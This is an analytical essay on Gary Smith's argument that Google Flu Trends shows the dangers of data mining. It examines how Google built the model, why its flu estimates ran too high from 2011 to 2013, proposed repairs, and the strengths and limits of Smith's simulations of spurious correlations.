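# Gary Smith on Google Flu Trends as a Warning About Data Mining

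## What Google Flu Trends was and how Gary Smith tells its story

Google Flu Trends (GFT) was a free public service that Google ran from 2008 to 2015. It estimated the current level of flu activity in the United States from how often people searched Google for certain terms. Its main appeal was speed, because Google could count searches within about a day, while the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes weekly flu figures with a lag of one to two weeks. GFT began as a showpiece for "big data", but it became a common example of how big data can go wrong after its estimates ran too high for a long stretch.

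Gary Smith, an emeritus professor of economics at Pomona College in California, is one of the people who use it that way. He studies stock market anomalies, statistical fallacies and the misuse of data. In *The AI Delusion* (2018) and later books and articles, he argues that computers find patterns easily but cannot judge which of them are meaningful.

GFT estimated the percentage of doctor visits in the current week that were for influenza-like illness (ILI), meaning a fever together with a cough or a sore throat. The CDC collects reports of this percentage from a network of doctors. It differs from the number of people with flu because it is a share of visits and because other infections cause some ILI cases. Forecasters call GFT's kind of estimate a nowcast, an estimate of a current value before the official figure is out.

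Smith uses "data mining" to mean searching data for patterns without first having a theory of what should be there, though the term is sometimes used neutrally for any analysis of large data sets. In *Data Mining* (2020), an article for Mind Matters, the news site of a research centre where he is a senior fellow, he contrasts this practice with an experiment by the naval doctor James Lind. In 1747 Lind took twelve sailors with scurvy, tried six proposed cures on two men each, and found that oranges and lemons worked. Smith's imaginary data miner would instead collect everything there is to know about the sailors, notice that the sick ones tend to have creased earlobes, short surnames and a fondness for pretzels, and then invent a reason. Smith writes that researchers once considered this about as bad as plagiarism, but that it is now everywhere.

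This danger is called overfitting, which happens when a model matches accidental features of past data and so does worse on new data. Analysts guard against it by separating the data they use to choose and fit a model (in-sample) from data that played no part in the fitting (out-of-sample). They often set aside part of the existing data, called holdout data, for one final test, as Google's team did.

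### How Google built the model

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues described the method in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (*Nature*, 2009). Five of the six worked at Google and the sixth at the CDC. They took 50 million of the most common queries, on every subject, from Google's US search logs for 2003 to 2008. For each query, they divided the number of searches in each state each week by all the searches made there that week. A query meant an exact string of words, so "indications of flu" and "flu indications" were separate candidates.

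Next they scored every query on its own. In each of nine CDC regions they fitted a small model in which the share of that one query predicted the ILI percentage. Fifty million queries in nine regions makes 450 million models, and the team spread the work over hundreds of machines. They had 128 usable weeks per region, from September 2003 to March 2007. They fitted each model to 96 of those weeks, measured the correlation between its estimates and the CDC's figures in the other 32, and repeated this until every week had served once as a test. That gave 36 correlations per query, four for each region. Before averaging them the team applied a standard transformation,

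z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

where r is the correlation. It stretches the scale near 1, so that a step from 0.95 to 0.97 counts for much more than a step from 0.45 to 0.47.

Using nine regions helped protect against flukes, since a random query is much less likely to follow nine regional curves than one. It is harder to say how much protection this gave, because flu comes to all nine regions in the colder months. The curves therefore resemble one another, and anything else people look up every winter will follow all of them to some degree.

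To decide how many queries to keep, the team added up the shares of different numbers of top-scoring queries and tested each total on out-of-sample weeks. The best total used 45 queries. All 45 had some connection with flu. Eleven concerned its complications, eight were about cold and flu remedies, and most of the rest named symptoms or medicines. Of the next 55 queries, 19 had nothing to do with flu, and these made up more than half of that group's search volume. Their topics included high school basketball. Performance dropped steeply once the team added the 81st query, "oscar nominations".

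The final model had a single input, the combined share of the 45 queries:

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q) + ε

Here P is the share of doctor visits that are for ILI, Q is the share of searches that belong to the 45 queries, β₀ and β₁ are numbers fitted to the data, and ε is the error. The logit, or log-odds, of P is ln(P / (1 − P)). It is about −3.89 in a week when 2% of visits are for ILI, and about −2.94 when 5% are. Log-odds can take any value, so a straight line fitted to them never produces a percentage below zero or above 100. The team fitted one line to all nine regions together, using 1,152 data points.

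Because Q is the only input, the estimate rises whenever people make more of these searches, whatever their reason. If β₁ were exactly 1, doubling the odds of a flu search would double the estimated odds of an ILI visit. Ginsberg and colleagues warned that in a pandemic, worried but healthy people might search too and inflate the estimates, and that even the recall of a popular cold remedy could set off a false alert. They also wrote that they did not intend the system to replace ordinary surveillance.

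By the team's own description, this was data mining in Smith's sense. They wrote that their method selected queries while "requiring no prior knowledge about influenza". They had considered removing unrelated queries at the start, but decided against it because a strict filter might discard something valuable, and because finding queries unrelated to flu at the top of the list would have been evidence that the method was invalid. They used their own judgment to check the result rather than to guide the search.

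The model passed its tests. On the weeks used for fitting, its estimates had a mean correlation of 0.90 with the CDC's figures, ranging from 0.80 to 0.96 across the regions. The team had kept 42 later weeks per region, from March 2007 to May 2008, out of every earlier step, and on those the mean correlation was 0.97, ranging from 0.92 to 0.99. The correlation with figures from the state of Utah was 0.90. The team also ran early versions live during the 2007–2008 season and sent the results to the CDC every week. In the Mid-Atlantic region, the estimates showed a sharp rise in early February 2008, and by 3 March they indicated that the peak had passed. The CDC's data later confirmed both.

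These results are good, and they are better on the new weeks than on the old ones, whereas gross overfitting would normally make them worse. But the 128 weeks of fitting data cover only four flu seasons, and the holdout weeks roughly one more, so the final test was whether a fifth season would resemble the first four. Correlation also measures only whether two lines rise and fall together, so estimates exactly twice as high as the truth every week would still have a correlation of 1.

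### Smith's version

Smith (2020) tells the story in *Data mining fool's gold*, an article in the *Journal of Information Technology*. He argues that large data sets inevitably contain many patterns, that algorithms have no effective way to tell the useful ones from coincidences, and that the coincidences multiply faster as data accumulate. He grants that data mining sometimes finds something useful.

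In a short passage quoted on the economics blog Conversable Economist in *Sounding an Alarm on Data Mining*, Smith writes that GFT "over-estimated the number of flu cases" in 100 of "the next 108 weeks" after Google's report. He puts the average overestimate at almost 100% and adds that the service has stopped making flu predictions. He credits the figures to Lazer and colleagues (2014).

The wording is loose in places. GFT estimated the current percentage of doctor visits, not the future number of flu cases. "Next" suggests that the 108 weeks came straight after the 2009 paper, but they began in August 2011.

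The other examples in Smith's article help show why he includes the Google Flu Trends passage. In one demonstration, which Conversable Economist also quotes, he ran a data-mining algorithm on three years of Donald Trump's tweets. The algorithm found that when Trump used the word "ever" more often, the low temperature in Moscow was higher four days later, by 3.3°F for a typical increase. It also linked the word "democrat" to a variable that Smith had filled with random numbers. Smith also describes two investment firms whose data-mined portfolios did somewhat worse than the S&P 500, and a British insurer that decided in 2016 to base car insurance rates on Facebook posts. He draws from these examples what he calls the paradox of big data. The more variables one searches, the less likely a given discovery is to be useful, even though having more variables seems to promise more reliable discoveries.

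GFT fits awkwardly in this group because people with a fever do look up flu symptoms, whereas there is no reason to expect Trump's vocabulary to affect the weather in Moscow.

Smith often makes the same argument without the flu case. In *AI is dangerous, but not for the reasons you think* (2019), a post for Oxford University Press's blog, he invented random spending figures for 1,000 imaginary people and found that those without heart attacks "spent" more on small appliances and household paper. In their book *The Phantom Pattern Problem* (2020), Smith and the statistician Jay Cordes call such coincidences phantom patterns. Cabrera's review of the book, *Correlation isn't good enough*, explains that these are accidental correlations in past data that have little or no value for prediction.

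In *Ransacking Flawed Data For Hidden Treasures Seldom Ends Well* (2020), also for Mind Matters, Smith tells the story most similar to the flu one, because it also starts from Google searches. In 2013 three researchers reported that investors could have used search volumes to decide when to buy and sell the Dow Jones Industrial Average. They had tried 98 keywords, each with six moving averages. Smith counts two possible trading rules for each combination, for a total of 1,176 strategies. The best one used the keyword "debt" and would have returned 23.0% a year between January 2004 and February 2011, against 2.2% for holding the index. When Smith followed the same rule forward to the end of 2018, it returned 2.81% a year, against 8.60% for holding the index.

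This is clearer evidence for his thesis than GFT. The researchers did not explain why the word should work, and its advantage vanished on fresh data, as one would expect if it had been chosen by luck from 1,176 candidates. GFT's search terms came from a far larger pool, but GFT had a plausible mechanism and had passed a test on an unused season before it went wrong. When it did, its estimates were too high in nearly every week, and coincidence alone does not obviously explain such a consistent error in one direction.

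*Ransacking Flawed Data* contains a second complaint that fits the flu case better. Smith writes that internet users are not a representative sample of the population, and that what they do online is not necessarily informative. This is an objection to the data rather than to the search for patterns, so it would apply even if a doctor had picked the model's 45 queries by hand.

### The claim Smith opposes

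Smith rejects a view that Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, put in its most extreme form in a 2008 essay called "The End of Theory". Anderson argued that with enough data "correlation is enough". He said scientists could stop looking for models, feed the numbers into very large computing clusters without any hypothesis, and let algorithms find patterns that science could not. The subtitle called the scientific method obsolete. Smith has quoted the essay repeatedly.

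Smith replies that patterns turn up even in random numbers, so finding one proves nothing. He also insists that a correlation will not last without a cause behind it, though he agrees that the cause may remain unknown. This is his answer to anyone who defends Anderson by saying that nobody needs to know why a correlation holds so long as it predicts.

GFT matters to this dispute because it seemed to show Anderson's programme working. It used no theory of flu, searched 50 million candidate queries, and achieved a correlation of 0.97 on new data. Its failure therefore counts against the boldest claims for the programme, but less against Ginsberg and colleagues, who built GFT. They never announced the end of theory, and they described their estimates as most useful for prompting further investigation and the collection of direct data on disease.

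The economics writer Tim Harford had used the case in this way six years before Smith. In *Big Data*, Harford (2014) criticized a milder version of Anderson's view, from a book by Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier, who held that causality was being "knocked off its pedestal" without disappearing altogether. Harford objected that an analysis of mere correlations is fragile, because someone who does not know what lies behind a correlation cannot know what might make it break down.

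*Data mining fool's gold* draws a different lesson. Smith argues that the typical data-mined pattern was never real and therefore fails on new data. Harford's point applies even to a real pattern, such as the tendency of sick people to search for flu remedies, because the circumstances that sustain it can change without the modeller noticing. If the flu correlations were coincidences, Google should have let experts choose the queries. If they were real but unstable, expert selection would not have been enough, and the model would have needed regular correction against new CDC figures.

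## What the flu estimates got wrong, and why

The first serious error in Google Flu Trends was an underestimate. In the spring of 2009 it largely missed a new H1N1 virus, swine flu, which began to spread in the United States outside the usual flu season. Santillana, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *What Can Digital Disease Detection Learn from (an External Revision to) Google Flu Trends?*, compared the original model's estimates with the CDC's figures for both waves of the pandemic. From late March to the start of August the correlation was only 0.29. In the larger autumn wave the model followed the rise and fall of the epidemic quite well, with a correlation of 0.92, but it put the peak at 4.3% of doctor visits, while the CDC reported 7.7%.

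Google replaced the model that September. The new version used about 160 search terms, still combined into a single input. The engineers removed terms about flu complications and terms that suggested only a general interest in the disease. They fitted the model to data from September 2003 to September 2009 and used it for about four years.

### The overestimates

At first the revised model seemed to work. Santillana and colleagues found that its national estimates had a typical error of about 0.3 percentage points between the end of 2009 and September 2012. But in the March 2014 *Science* article that Smith cites, David Lazer, a political scientist at Northeastern University, and three colleagues showed that the estimates had begun to run too high. GFT overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks between 21 August 2011 and 1 September 2013, and in the 2011–2012 season it overshot by more than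 50%.

Few people noticed the error at the time, probably because there was little flu that winter, so a large proportional error was only a few percentage points. In their follow-up paper, *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) calculated that GFT was about 65% above the CDC's figure in the first week of 2012. In percentage points, that gap was only a fifth of the gap a year later.

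The 2012–2013 season came early and was severe, and GFT's estimate peaked at 10.6% of doctor visits, against 6.1% in the CDC's data. Accounts disagree about the size of the error. *Nature* reported in February 2013 that the estimate was almost double the CDC's, the *Science* article said more than double, and Lazer, in a post announcing that article, wrote that GFT had overshot the peak by 130%. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* (Martin, Xu and Yasui, 2014) gives 74%.

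The timing of the peaks explains most of the disagreement. The CDC's figure peaked in Christmas week and GFT's three weeks later. Comparing the two peaks gives an overestimate of 74%, but the CDC's figure had already fallen by the week of GFT's peak. A chart drawn during the season, Winstein's *Google Flu Trends appears to be overstating 2012-13 U.S. flu intensity* (2013), shows a gap of 6.3 percentage points in that week, which makes GFT's estimate about two and a half times the CDC's.

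Martin and colleagues add that the CDC's Christmas peak may have been partly artificial. Fewer people see a doctor for other reasons over the holidays, so the share of visits for ILI rises even if the number of ILI visits does not. The number of ILI visits peaked in the second week of January, only a week before GFT's estimate did.

Google announced a third version in October 2013. It damped sudden spikes that the engineers attributed to news coverage, and it replaced ordinary regression with ElasticNet, which shrinks the weights of weak predictors and drops some altogether. The overestimates became smaller but continued. Lazer and colleagues found in the follow-up that GFT was too high in 23 of the next 31 weeks, with a peak about 30% above the CDC's. Martin and colleagues put the excess at the same peak at only 9.1%, possibly because they compared the two peaks, which again fell in different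 weeks.

Google made its last revision in August 2014. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, found no marked improvement. Google stopped publishing estimates in August 2015 and gave no reason. In Kandula and Shaman's figures, the typical error across the country's regions was about 2.4 percentage points in 2012–2013, compared with 0.5 to 0.7 in each of the other five seasons from 2009 to 2015.

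### Smith's figures

Smith correctly counts 100 weeks out of 108, but his loose dating skips the two and a half years in which GFT first underestimated flu and Google then replaced the model. The 108 weeks come from the third and fourth seasons of the 160-term version, so they are not a direct test of the 45 queries that Ginsberg and colleagues described in 2009.

His other figure, an average overestimate of almost 100%, does not appear in the main text of the *Science* article, and later work makes it very hard to believe. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) reports that GFT's average percentage error, ignoring direction, was 20% over the roughly 380 weeks for which the CDC's first-release figures survive. Those weeks include all of Smith's 108. Even if GFT had been exactly right in every other week, its average error over the 108 could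 not have been much above 70%. It was far from right in 2009, so the true average must have been lower still. The CDC's later revisions to its national figures are too small to explain the difference. An overestimate of 100% or more does fit January 2013, and Smith may have taken a figure for the worst weeks as an average for the whole period.

### Comparison with the CDC's own older data

A fair test of GFT is whether it improved on the CDC's delayed figures. Lazer and colleagues ran this test in *Science*, comparing models by mean absolute error (MAE), which is the average size of their misses, regardless of direction, in percentage points of doctor visits. A model that adjusted older CDC figures for the time of year clearly beat GFT, and a model that used both GFT and CDC data did better than either. Even CDC data three weeks old gave a better estimate of current flu than GFT did.

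| Test | GFT alone | CDC data alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazer and colleagues in *Science*, 2009 version | 0.486 | 0.311 | 0.232 |
| Lazer and colleagues, follow-up, 2013 version | 0.211 | 0.233 | 0.085 |
| Katsikopoulos and colleagues, all versions, 2007–2015 | 0.38 | 0.20 | not tested |

The follow-up covers only about 30 weeks, and none of its national differences is statistically significant. But when Lazer and colleagues pooled the regional results, the advantage of combining the sources was significant.

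Katsikopoulos and colleagues, including the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, compared GFT with a "recency heuristic," which predicts that this week's percentage will equal last week's. The heuristic has no parameters to fit, and its MAE was about half of GFT's.

The main test used the CDC's final figures, which nobody had at the time. Doctors' reports arrive gradually, and the CDC keeps revising a week's figure for at least two or three weeks. When Katsikopoulos and colleagues repeated the test with the figures as first released, the heuristic's lead over GFT shrank but remained large, with an MAE of 0.27 against 0.42, both higher than before.

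The economist Jennifer Castle explains why such a crude rule won in a reply to the study, *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2021). Suppose the average level of a series shifts from μ to μ*. A model with the old average built into it will miss by about μ* − μ every week until someone refits it. The recency rule misses by that amount once and then starts from the new level. But its forecasts are noisier, because they carry over any random variation in last week's figure, and they always lag behind an epidemic that is growing exponentially. Castle concludes that the rule won because it adapts, and that a complicated model could adapt too. On this view, GFT's central weakness was that it assumed a fixed relation between searches and doctor visits.

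### The proposed causes

Lazer and colleagues argued in *Science* that the original model was overfitted. Because Google had 50 million candidate searches and only 1,152 data points, they thought it was very likely to pick up terms that matched the flu curve but had nothing to do with flu. They cited the searches for high school basketball as an example and described the model as partly a detector of winter. That would explain why it missed an epidemic that began in spring.

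The basketball searches are weaker evidence than they look, because they never entered the estimates. Lazer and colleagues wrote that Google's team had weeded such terms out by hand, but basketball had ranked below the 45 queries that were used. A milder version of the charge is more convincing. Searches for cold remedies do concern illness, but people make them every winter, whether or not there is much flu. *Nature* reported a competing explanation for 2009, that people may have searched differently during a pandemic.

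Overfitting is a poorer explanation for the later overestimates. Santillana and colleagues built a replacement model from the 100 searches that best matched the CDC's data up to March 2009, without removing irrelevant ones such as searches for the Harlem Globetrotters, Las Vegas shows in March and spring training for the St. Louis Cardinals. The model still beat GFT in every week of the 2012–2013 season, because it re-estimated the weight of each term every week and gave many of the irrelevant ones little or no weight.

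Castle points out that a good model can also fail when circumstances change, so a failed forecast does not prove overfitting. She adds that a strict enough test controls overfitting. If 10,000 irrelevant candidates each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing, one will pass on average. With 50 million irrelevant candidates, 5,000 would pass the same test, so a search on Google's scale needs a much stricter one.

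Lazer and colleagues preferred another explanation for the overestimates, which they called algorithm dynamics. By this they meant changes in a company's service, or in how people use it, that alter the data the service produces. Google's official search blog reported 86 changes in June and July 2012 alone. Two earlier changes look especially relevant. In June 2011 Google began to suggest related searches, so someone who looked up flu might go on to search for flu treatments. In February 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses for searches on symptoms such as "fever" or "cough", which may have led some people to look up how a cold differs from flu. Either change could produce more flu searches from the same number of sick people, and GFT would count the extra searches as more illness.

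The timing fits, since the run of high estimates began in August 2011. Lazer and colleagues also found that searches for flu treatments, and for ways to tell a cold from flu, rose and fell with GFT's errors. This evidence is still circumstantial, because nobody outside Google could check whether those searches were in the model. Google never published the full list of terms, and Lazer gave it "an F on replication" in Live Science's *Data Fail! How Google Flu Trends Fell Way Short*.

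Even the published estimates were confusing. Lazer and colleagues found in the follow-up that a file labelled as the 2009 model's output for earlier years held the 2008 model's results. For 6 October 2013, two Google files supposedly from the same model gave estimates of 1.405% and 0.328%.

Google's engineers proposed that the estimates were wrong because news coverage in the winter of 2012–2013 had led worried people to search, a danger Ginsberg and colleagues had warned about in 2009. The coverage was certainly heavy, and New York declared a public health emergency in January 2013.

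Lazer and colleagues doubted that this was the main cause. The errors had begun more than a year earlier, and Lazer's team noted that the 2009 version had not made comparable errors during the bird flu scare of 2005–2006 or the swine flu pandemic. The first objection is strong. The second is weaker because Google had fitted that version to data that included the bird flu scare and the first months of swine flu, so good results for those periods show only that the model matched data used to fit it. The autumn wave of 2009 is a fairer test, and Martin and colleagues say that the revised model performed better then than the original had in the spring.

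The two explanations can both be right. Changes to Google's search service could have raised the estimates from 2011 on, and alarming news about flu could have pushed them much higher in one winter. Nobody has measured how much each contributed.

Lack of upkeep explains why the errors lasted. The epidemiologist John Brownstein told *Nature* in 2013 that such models need recalibrating every year. Google took more than nine months after the January 2013 peak to release a corrected version. Katsikopoulos and colleagues observed that the first two versions of GFT both got worse as they aged, as one would expect if search habits drift and nobody adjusts the model. Lazer and colleagues pointed out in *Science* that GFT's error in one week helped to predict its error in the next, so comparing recent estimates with CDC reports would have revealed much of the problem.

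### Repaired versions

Several groups showed that GFT's estimates still contained useful information. The simplest repair came from Martin and colleagues, who kept the weekly changes in GFT and threw away its level:

estimate for this week = C × [1 + 0.65 × (G₁ / G₀ − 1)]

Here C is the CDC's first figure for last week, and G₀ and G₁ are GFT's estimates for last week and this week. If C is 4% and GFT's estimate has risen by a fifth, the new estimate is 4% × 1.13, or about 4.5%. If GFT's estimates were double the true level every week, the new estimate would not change, because the doubling cancels out in the ratio.

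With this correction, the 2012–2013 peak came out 2% too low instead of 74% too high. Over the three seasons from 2010 to 2013, the sum of squared errors fell from 177.4 to 12.1. Most of that improvement came from the CDC's data, since using last week's CDC figure alone gave 17.0, and adding GFT reduced that by 29%. The number 0.65 came from the same three seasons, which makes the result look a little better than it should. But Martin and colleagues got 0.66 using only data from before the bad winter, so Google could have made almost the same correction in advance.

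Santillana and colleagues rebuilt the model, giving each search term its own weight and refitting the weights every week to CDC data that was two weeks old. The new model put the peak of the autumn 2009 wave at 8.0%, close to the CDC's 7.7%. It overestimated the 2012–2013 peak, at 7.7% against the true 6.1%, but began to correct itself two weeks later. They ran the model on past data, so these results do not show how it would have done in live use.

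Preis and Moat (2014), in *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, found that adding GFT to past flu data reduced the out-of-sample mean absolute error by 16.0% to 52.7%, depending on how much recent history they used to fit the model. Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, built a model that adjusts as search behaviour changes. It outperformed earlier search-based models, including the last version of GFT.

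Kandula and Shaman offer the fullest defence of GFT. They argue that critics judged it against goals it was never meant to meet, since its developers had proposed it as a supplement to ordinary surveillance. They corrected each estimate with a statistical model that used the previous three weeks of GFT and CDC figures. This reduced the mean squared error from 5.75 to 0.62 in 2012–2013, and by 44% overall in the other seasons. Using the corrected estimates also reduced the mean squared error of flu forecasts one to four weeks ahead by about a fifth.

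Kandula and Shaman overstate their case when they write that the corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's own first figure for the same week. In their season-by-season results, outside 2012–2013, the CDC's first figure had the smaller error in three of the four seasons they corrected. The search data did provide an estimate about a week earlier, and it was better than the one they could get by projecting the CDC's figures forward. They also report that their own search-based estimates had no large errors in 2017–2018 and 2018–2019, when flu outbreaks were unusually large and long.

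## Smith's simulations of data mining, and how far they explain the flu case

Smith bases his general case against data mining mainly on computer simulations in *The paradox of big data* (2020), a short paper in *SN Applied Sciences*. The simulations show what a standard search procedure finds when most of the data are random numbers. The more closely the candidate queries for Google Flu Trends resembled random numbers, the more the simulations explain about it.

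### The paradox of big data

Smith begins with coin flips. Ten flips have a 0.2% chance of all landing the same way. In 1,000 flips, the chance of a streak of ten or more is 62%, and in 10,000 such a streak is almost certain. Likewise, someone who tries enough useless predictors will find some that seem to work. The usual test of a correlation is its p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a correlation at least as strong as the one observed. If the threshold is 0.05, about one useless predictor in twenty passes.

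In a column for Bloomberg, Smith (2022) adds that the number of real relationships left to discover may be limited, while coincidences multiply as data accumulate. The chance that a randomly discovered pattern is real then approaches zero. If T candidates are real and all of them pass the test, and N candidates are useless, then

share of discoveries that are real = T / (T + 0.05 × N).

With five real candidates and 95 useless ones, about half of the discoveries are real. With 995 useless ones, only 9% are.

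This result depends on T staying fixed while N grows, but new data can also add real predictors. For example, Google's logs contain many ways of asking about a fever. The result also depends on keeping the threshold at 0.05 however many candidates there are. *The Perils of Advocacy* (2023), which cites Smith's paper, describes a standard correction by the statisticians Benjamini and Hochberg that makes the test stricter as the number of predictors grows, though this also makes real effects harder to find.

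Some researchers ignore the problem. Smith cites a study that estimated 810 relationships between bitcoin returns and other variables and reported 63 as significant at the 10% level, fewer than the roughly 81 that random numbers would have produced.

For theoretical support, Smith relies on *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (Calude and Longo, 2016), which uses Ramsey theory, the branch of mathematics that studies patterns every sufficiently large collection must contain. For example, any group of six people includes three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. Calude and Longo prove that every data set above a certain size contains any given type of correlation, even if the data are random. The sizes in such theorems can be astronomically large, so it is Smith's simulations, not the proof, that show the problem is serious in ordinary databases.

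### How the simulations worked

In each run, Smith generated up to 1,000 candidate predictors, all of them independent random numbers. He then computed the quantity to be predicted from five true variables:

Y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + β₃X₃ + β₄X₄ + β₅X₅ + v

Each β is a random number between 2 and 4, and v is random error. In one set of simulations, the list of candidates left out the five true variables, so no candidate had a real connection with Y. In the other, the list included the true variables along with unrelated ones, which Smith calls nuisance variables.

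Smith then chose the predictors by stepwise regression, which starts with an empty model, adds the candidate with the lowest p-value, and repeats until no remaining candidate has a p-value below 0.05. He used this shortcut because there are about 2.66 × 10²³ ways to choose up to ten variables from 1,000. He fitted each model to half of the observations and measured the correlation between its predictions and the actual values in each half. He ran every setting 100,000 times.

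The table gives Smith's averages for models fitted to 100 observations.

| Number of candidates | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No true variables: in-sample correlation | 0.385 | 0.549 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Five true variables: nuisance share of those selected | 37.1% | 59.9% | 96.2% | 96.9% |
| Five true variables: in-sample correlation | 0.714 | 0.780 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Five true variables: out-of-sample correlation | 0.543 | 0.478 | 0.266 | 0.245 |

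The out-of-sample correlation averaged zero when none of the candidate variables was real. When five were real, the correlation fell most with 50 observations and 1,000 candidates, from 1.000 in-sample to 0.097 out-of-sample.

With 500 or more candidate variables, the procedure selected about 97 for 100 observations. A regression with almost as many coefficients as data points can fit nearly any data, which explains the perfect in-sample scores. GFT's final model had only one input and two fitted coefficients for 1,152 data points, so any overfitting had to come from the choice of queries.

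In his text, Smith attributes one of the perfect scores to 1,000 observations, but his table gives 0.164 for that case and 1.000 for 1,000 candidate variables. The slip matters because extra observations help. With 1,000 candidates, five of them real, the out-of-sample correlation rose from 0.097 to 0.503 when Smith increased the observations used to fit the model from 50 to 1,000. The paradox therefore concerns adding variables, not observations.

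Smith also argues that nuisance variables crowd out true ones. With 100 observations and 100 candidate variables, the model omitted at least one of the five true variables 50.2% of the time. But crowding explains only a small part of this. When the five true variables were the only candidates, the procedure still selected an average of just 4.50, because the others did not reach significance. Adding 95 nuisance variables reduced the average to about 4.3.

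The true variables also seem to have been weaker than the paper describes. Smith gives a standard deviation of 5 for the predictors and 20 for the error. With those settings, the true variables would account for about 74% of the variance of Y, and a model with their exact coefficients would reach a correlation of 0.86. Smith's out-of-sample correlations level off at about 0.65, which would fit coefficients half as large. Data mining would be less likely to miss stronger variables. This discrepancy does not affect the results with no true variables.

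### The limits of holdout tests

Defenders of data mining usually argue that testing on holdout data will expose coincidences. Smith replies that if one useless candidate in 20 passes a test by luck, one in 400 will pass two. If a pattern fails the holdout test, the algorithm can also keep searching until it finds one that passes.

If all 50 million queries in GFT had been independent noise, 125,000 would have passed two tests at the 5% level. Half of those would have had a positive correlation in one test and a negative one in the other, leaving 62,500 with the same sign in both. This is only an illustration, since Google's team ranked the queries by fit and did not use such a rule.

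Smith made the same point with real data by mining Donald Trump's tweets. His algorithm used tenfold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests a model on each part after fitting it to the other nine. According to passages quoted by Conversable Economist, it still found that the low temperature in Pyongyang fell by 4.65°F five days after a typical increase in Trump's use of the word "wall". Smith meant the paper as satire. He says he wrote its conclusion, which praised data mining for its "trustworthy predictions", with tongue in cheek, in a Bloomberg column extracted in Mind Matters' *Studies Based On Data Mining Can Turn Out To Be Nonsense*.

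Google's team also used cross-validation to choose the queries, so Smith's objection applies to that step. It applies much less to their final test, because they ran one finished model on 42 weeks of data they had not used to build it. Testing many candidate models on the same holdout data makes it more likely that a useless one will pass by chance.

Smith's results show that a single holdout test is quite effective. He writes that many of his useless models did as well out-of-sample as in-sample, but he does not say how many. Few models with a good in-sample fit can have done so, because in 100 fresh observations about 95% of chance correlations lie within 0.2 of zero. That is far below the in-sample correlation of 0.549 that the procedure achieved with 100 useless candidates.

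### Coincidence, season and a changing source

*Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015) proposes a useful check of whether a data-mined result is better than the best one that unrelated predictors would produce by chance. A rough calculation for GFT assumes that the 50 million queries were independent noise and that the 128 weeks were independent of one another. The best query would then have a correlation of about 0.46 with the flu curve in a single region, and the correlation for the sum of the best 45 would exceed 0.9. Smith is therefore right that a close fit to past data proves little after a search this large. But on new weeks the correlation of that sum would fall to about zero, whereas GFT's was 0.97.

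GFT's queries were not independent noise, and some of them may have tracked winter rather than flu. *The Perils of Advocacy* treats such proxy variables as a separate problem from false positives, one that can arise even when researchers consider only plausible predictors. Smith excluded this problem from his simulations by making the candidate predictors independent, so that none could act as a proxy for another.

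One of his earlier examples is closer to the flu case. In *Be Wary of Black-Box Trading Algorithms*, Smith (2019) tried to predict the S&P 500 stock index in 2016 using pairs of variables from a list of 100. The best pair, the daily high temperature in Curtin, Australia, and the daily low in Antelope, Montana, gave a correlation of 0.93. Two columns of independent noise would have given a far lower correlation over a year of trading days, but temperatures change gradually with the seasons, and two gradual curves can easily match the gradual part of a third.

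A search term that is popular in winter will pass a holdout test if the holdout data contain another ordinary winter, as Google's did. It will fail when flu arrives out of season, as in the spring of 2009. More generally, Calude and Longo point out that even in a system that follows fixed laws, the time before a similar state returns grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe it. A few years of data may therefore contain nothing like the next situation, and Google fitted its model to four flu seasons that did not include a pandemic.

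Smith's usual test for a meaningful pattern does not separate winter searches from real signs of flu. Cabrera explains in his review of *The Phantom Pattern Problem* that Smith and Cordes count a correlation as meaningful if it has a causal explanation, including a common cause. Winter is a common cause of flu and of searches for high school basketball, so the correlation between them is meaningful by this definition, although it would be useless in a spring epidemic.

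Most of the 45 queries had a more direct link to illness, which complicates the charge that GFT lacked theory. In *The paradox of big data*, Smith imagines pebbles from a 3D printer that sets colour and texture independently. If the yellow pebbles happen to be bumpier, the pattern will not last. But if pebbles from a lake show the same pattern for some physical reason, colour may be a useful predictor of texture even for someone who does not know the reason. The queries' link to illness makes GFT more like the lake case.

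The ranking also did better than Smith's simulations would suggest. He writes that algorithms "cannot effectively distinguish between true variables and nuisance variables". When he simulated 1,000 candidate variables, more than 90% of those his procedure selected were nuisance variables. Google's ranking put 45 queries with some connection to flu at the top. Smith could fairly answer that people had to recognise the connection, and that many of the queries ranked just below those 45 had none.

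The pattern of GFT's errors helps to distinguish between the explanations. Coincidental queries should mostly add random error as soon as the model is applied to new data, so they do not explain the long run of overestimates. A model that partly detects winter should miss epidemics in spring, overestimate flu in mild winters and underestimate it in severe ones. This fits the spring of 2009 and the mild winter of 2011–2012, but not 2012–2013, when flu was severe and GFT's estimates were far too high. People must have searched more for each case of illness that winter, because of news coverage, changes to Google's service or both.

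Smith's simulations could not have shown such a change, because the coefficients linking the predictors to Y are the same in both halves of the data. He also centred each half on its own average and scored the models by correlation, so a consistent overestimate would not have lowered a model's score.

### Responses to Smith

The *Journal of Information Technology* published two comments on *Data mining fool's gold* in 2021. Roger Schank, a veteran AI researcher, wrote the two-page *A comment on Gary Smith's "Data Mining Fool's Gold"*. Rudy Hirschheim, who works on information systems, wrote a longer one. dblp's online contents list for the 2021 volume, *Journal of Information Technology, Volume 36*, shows no reply from Smith.

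Hirschheim (2020), in *The attack on understanding*, calls Smith's article "insightful" and shares his doubts about big data, but thinks that academic theory has the same weakness. Both produce knowledge, such as supposed relationships between variables, but not understanding, by which he means knowing how to use that knowledge in practice. This is a problem for Smith, whose remedy is to begin with a theory. The theory that sick people search for remedies was correct, but Google could not have used it to work out when to stop trusting the search counts.

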